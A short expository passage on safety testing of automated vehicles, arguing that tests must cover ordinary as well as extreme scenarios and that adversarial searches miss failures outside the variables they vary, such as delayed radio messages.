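*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that an automated vehicle that survives the hardest cases may still fail in easier ones. For instance, a car might brake correctly when another cuts in 15 m ahead, but when the gap is 25 m, it might try to overtake and hit a third vehicle. The designer therefore has to test ordinary situations as well as extreme ones.

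Finally, an adversary can find only the unsafe states it can produce with the variables the designer lets it control. Feng, Sun and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. Connected vehicles can receive radio messages late, but HSS and its successor MASS both assume that every message arrives on time. A search would have to delay or drop messages to test that assumption.
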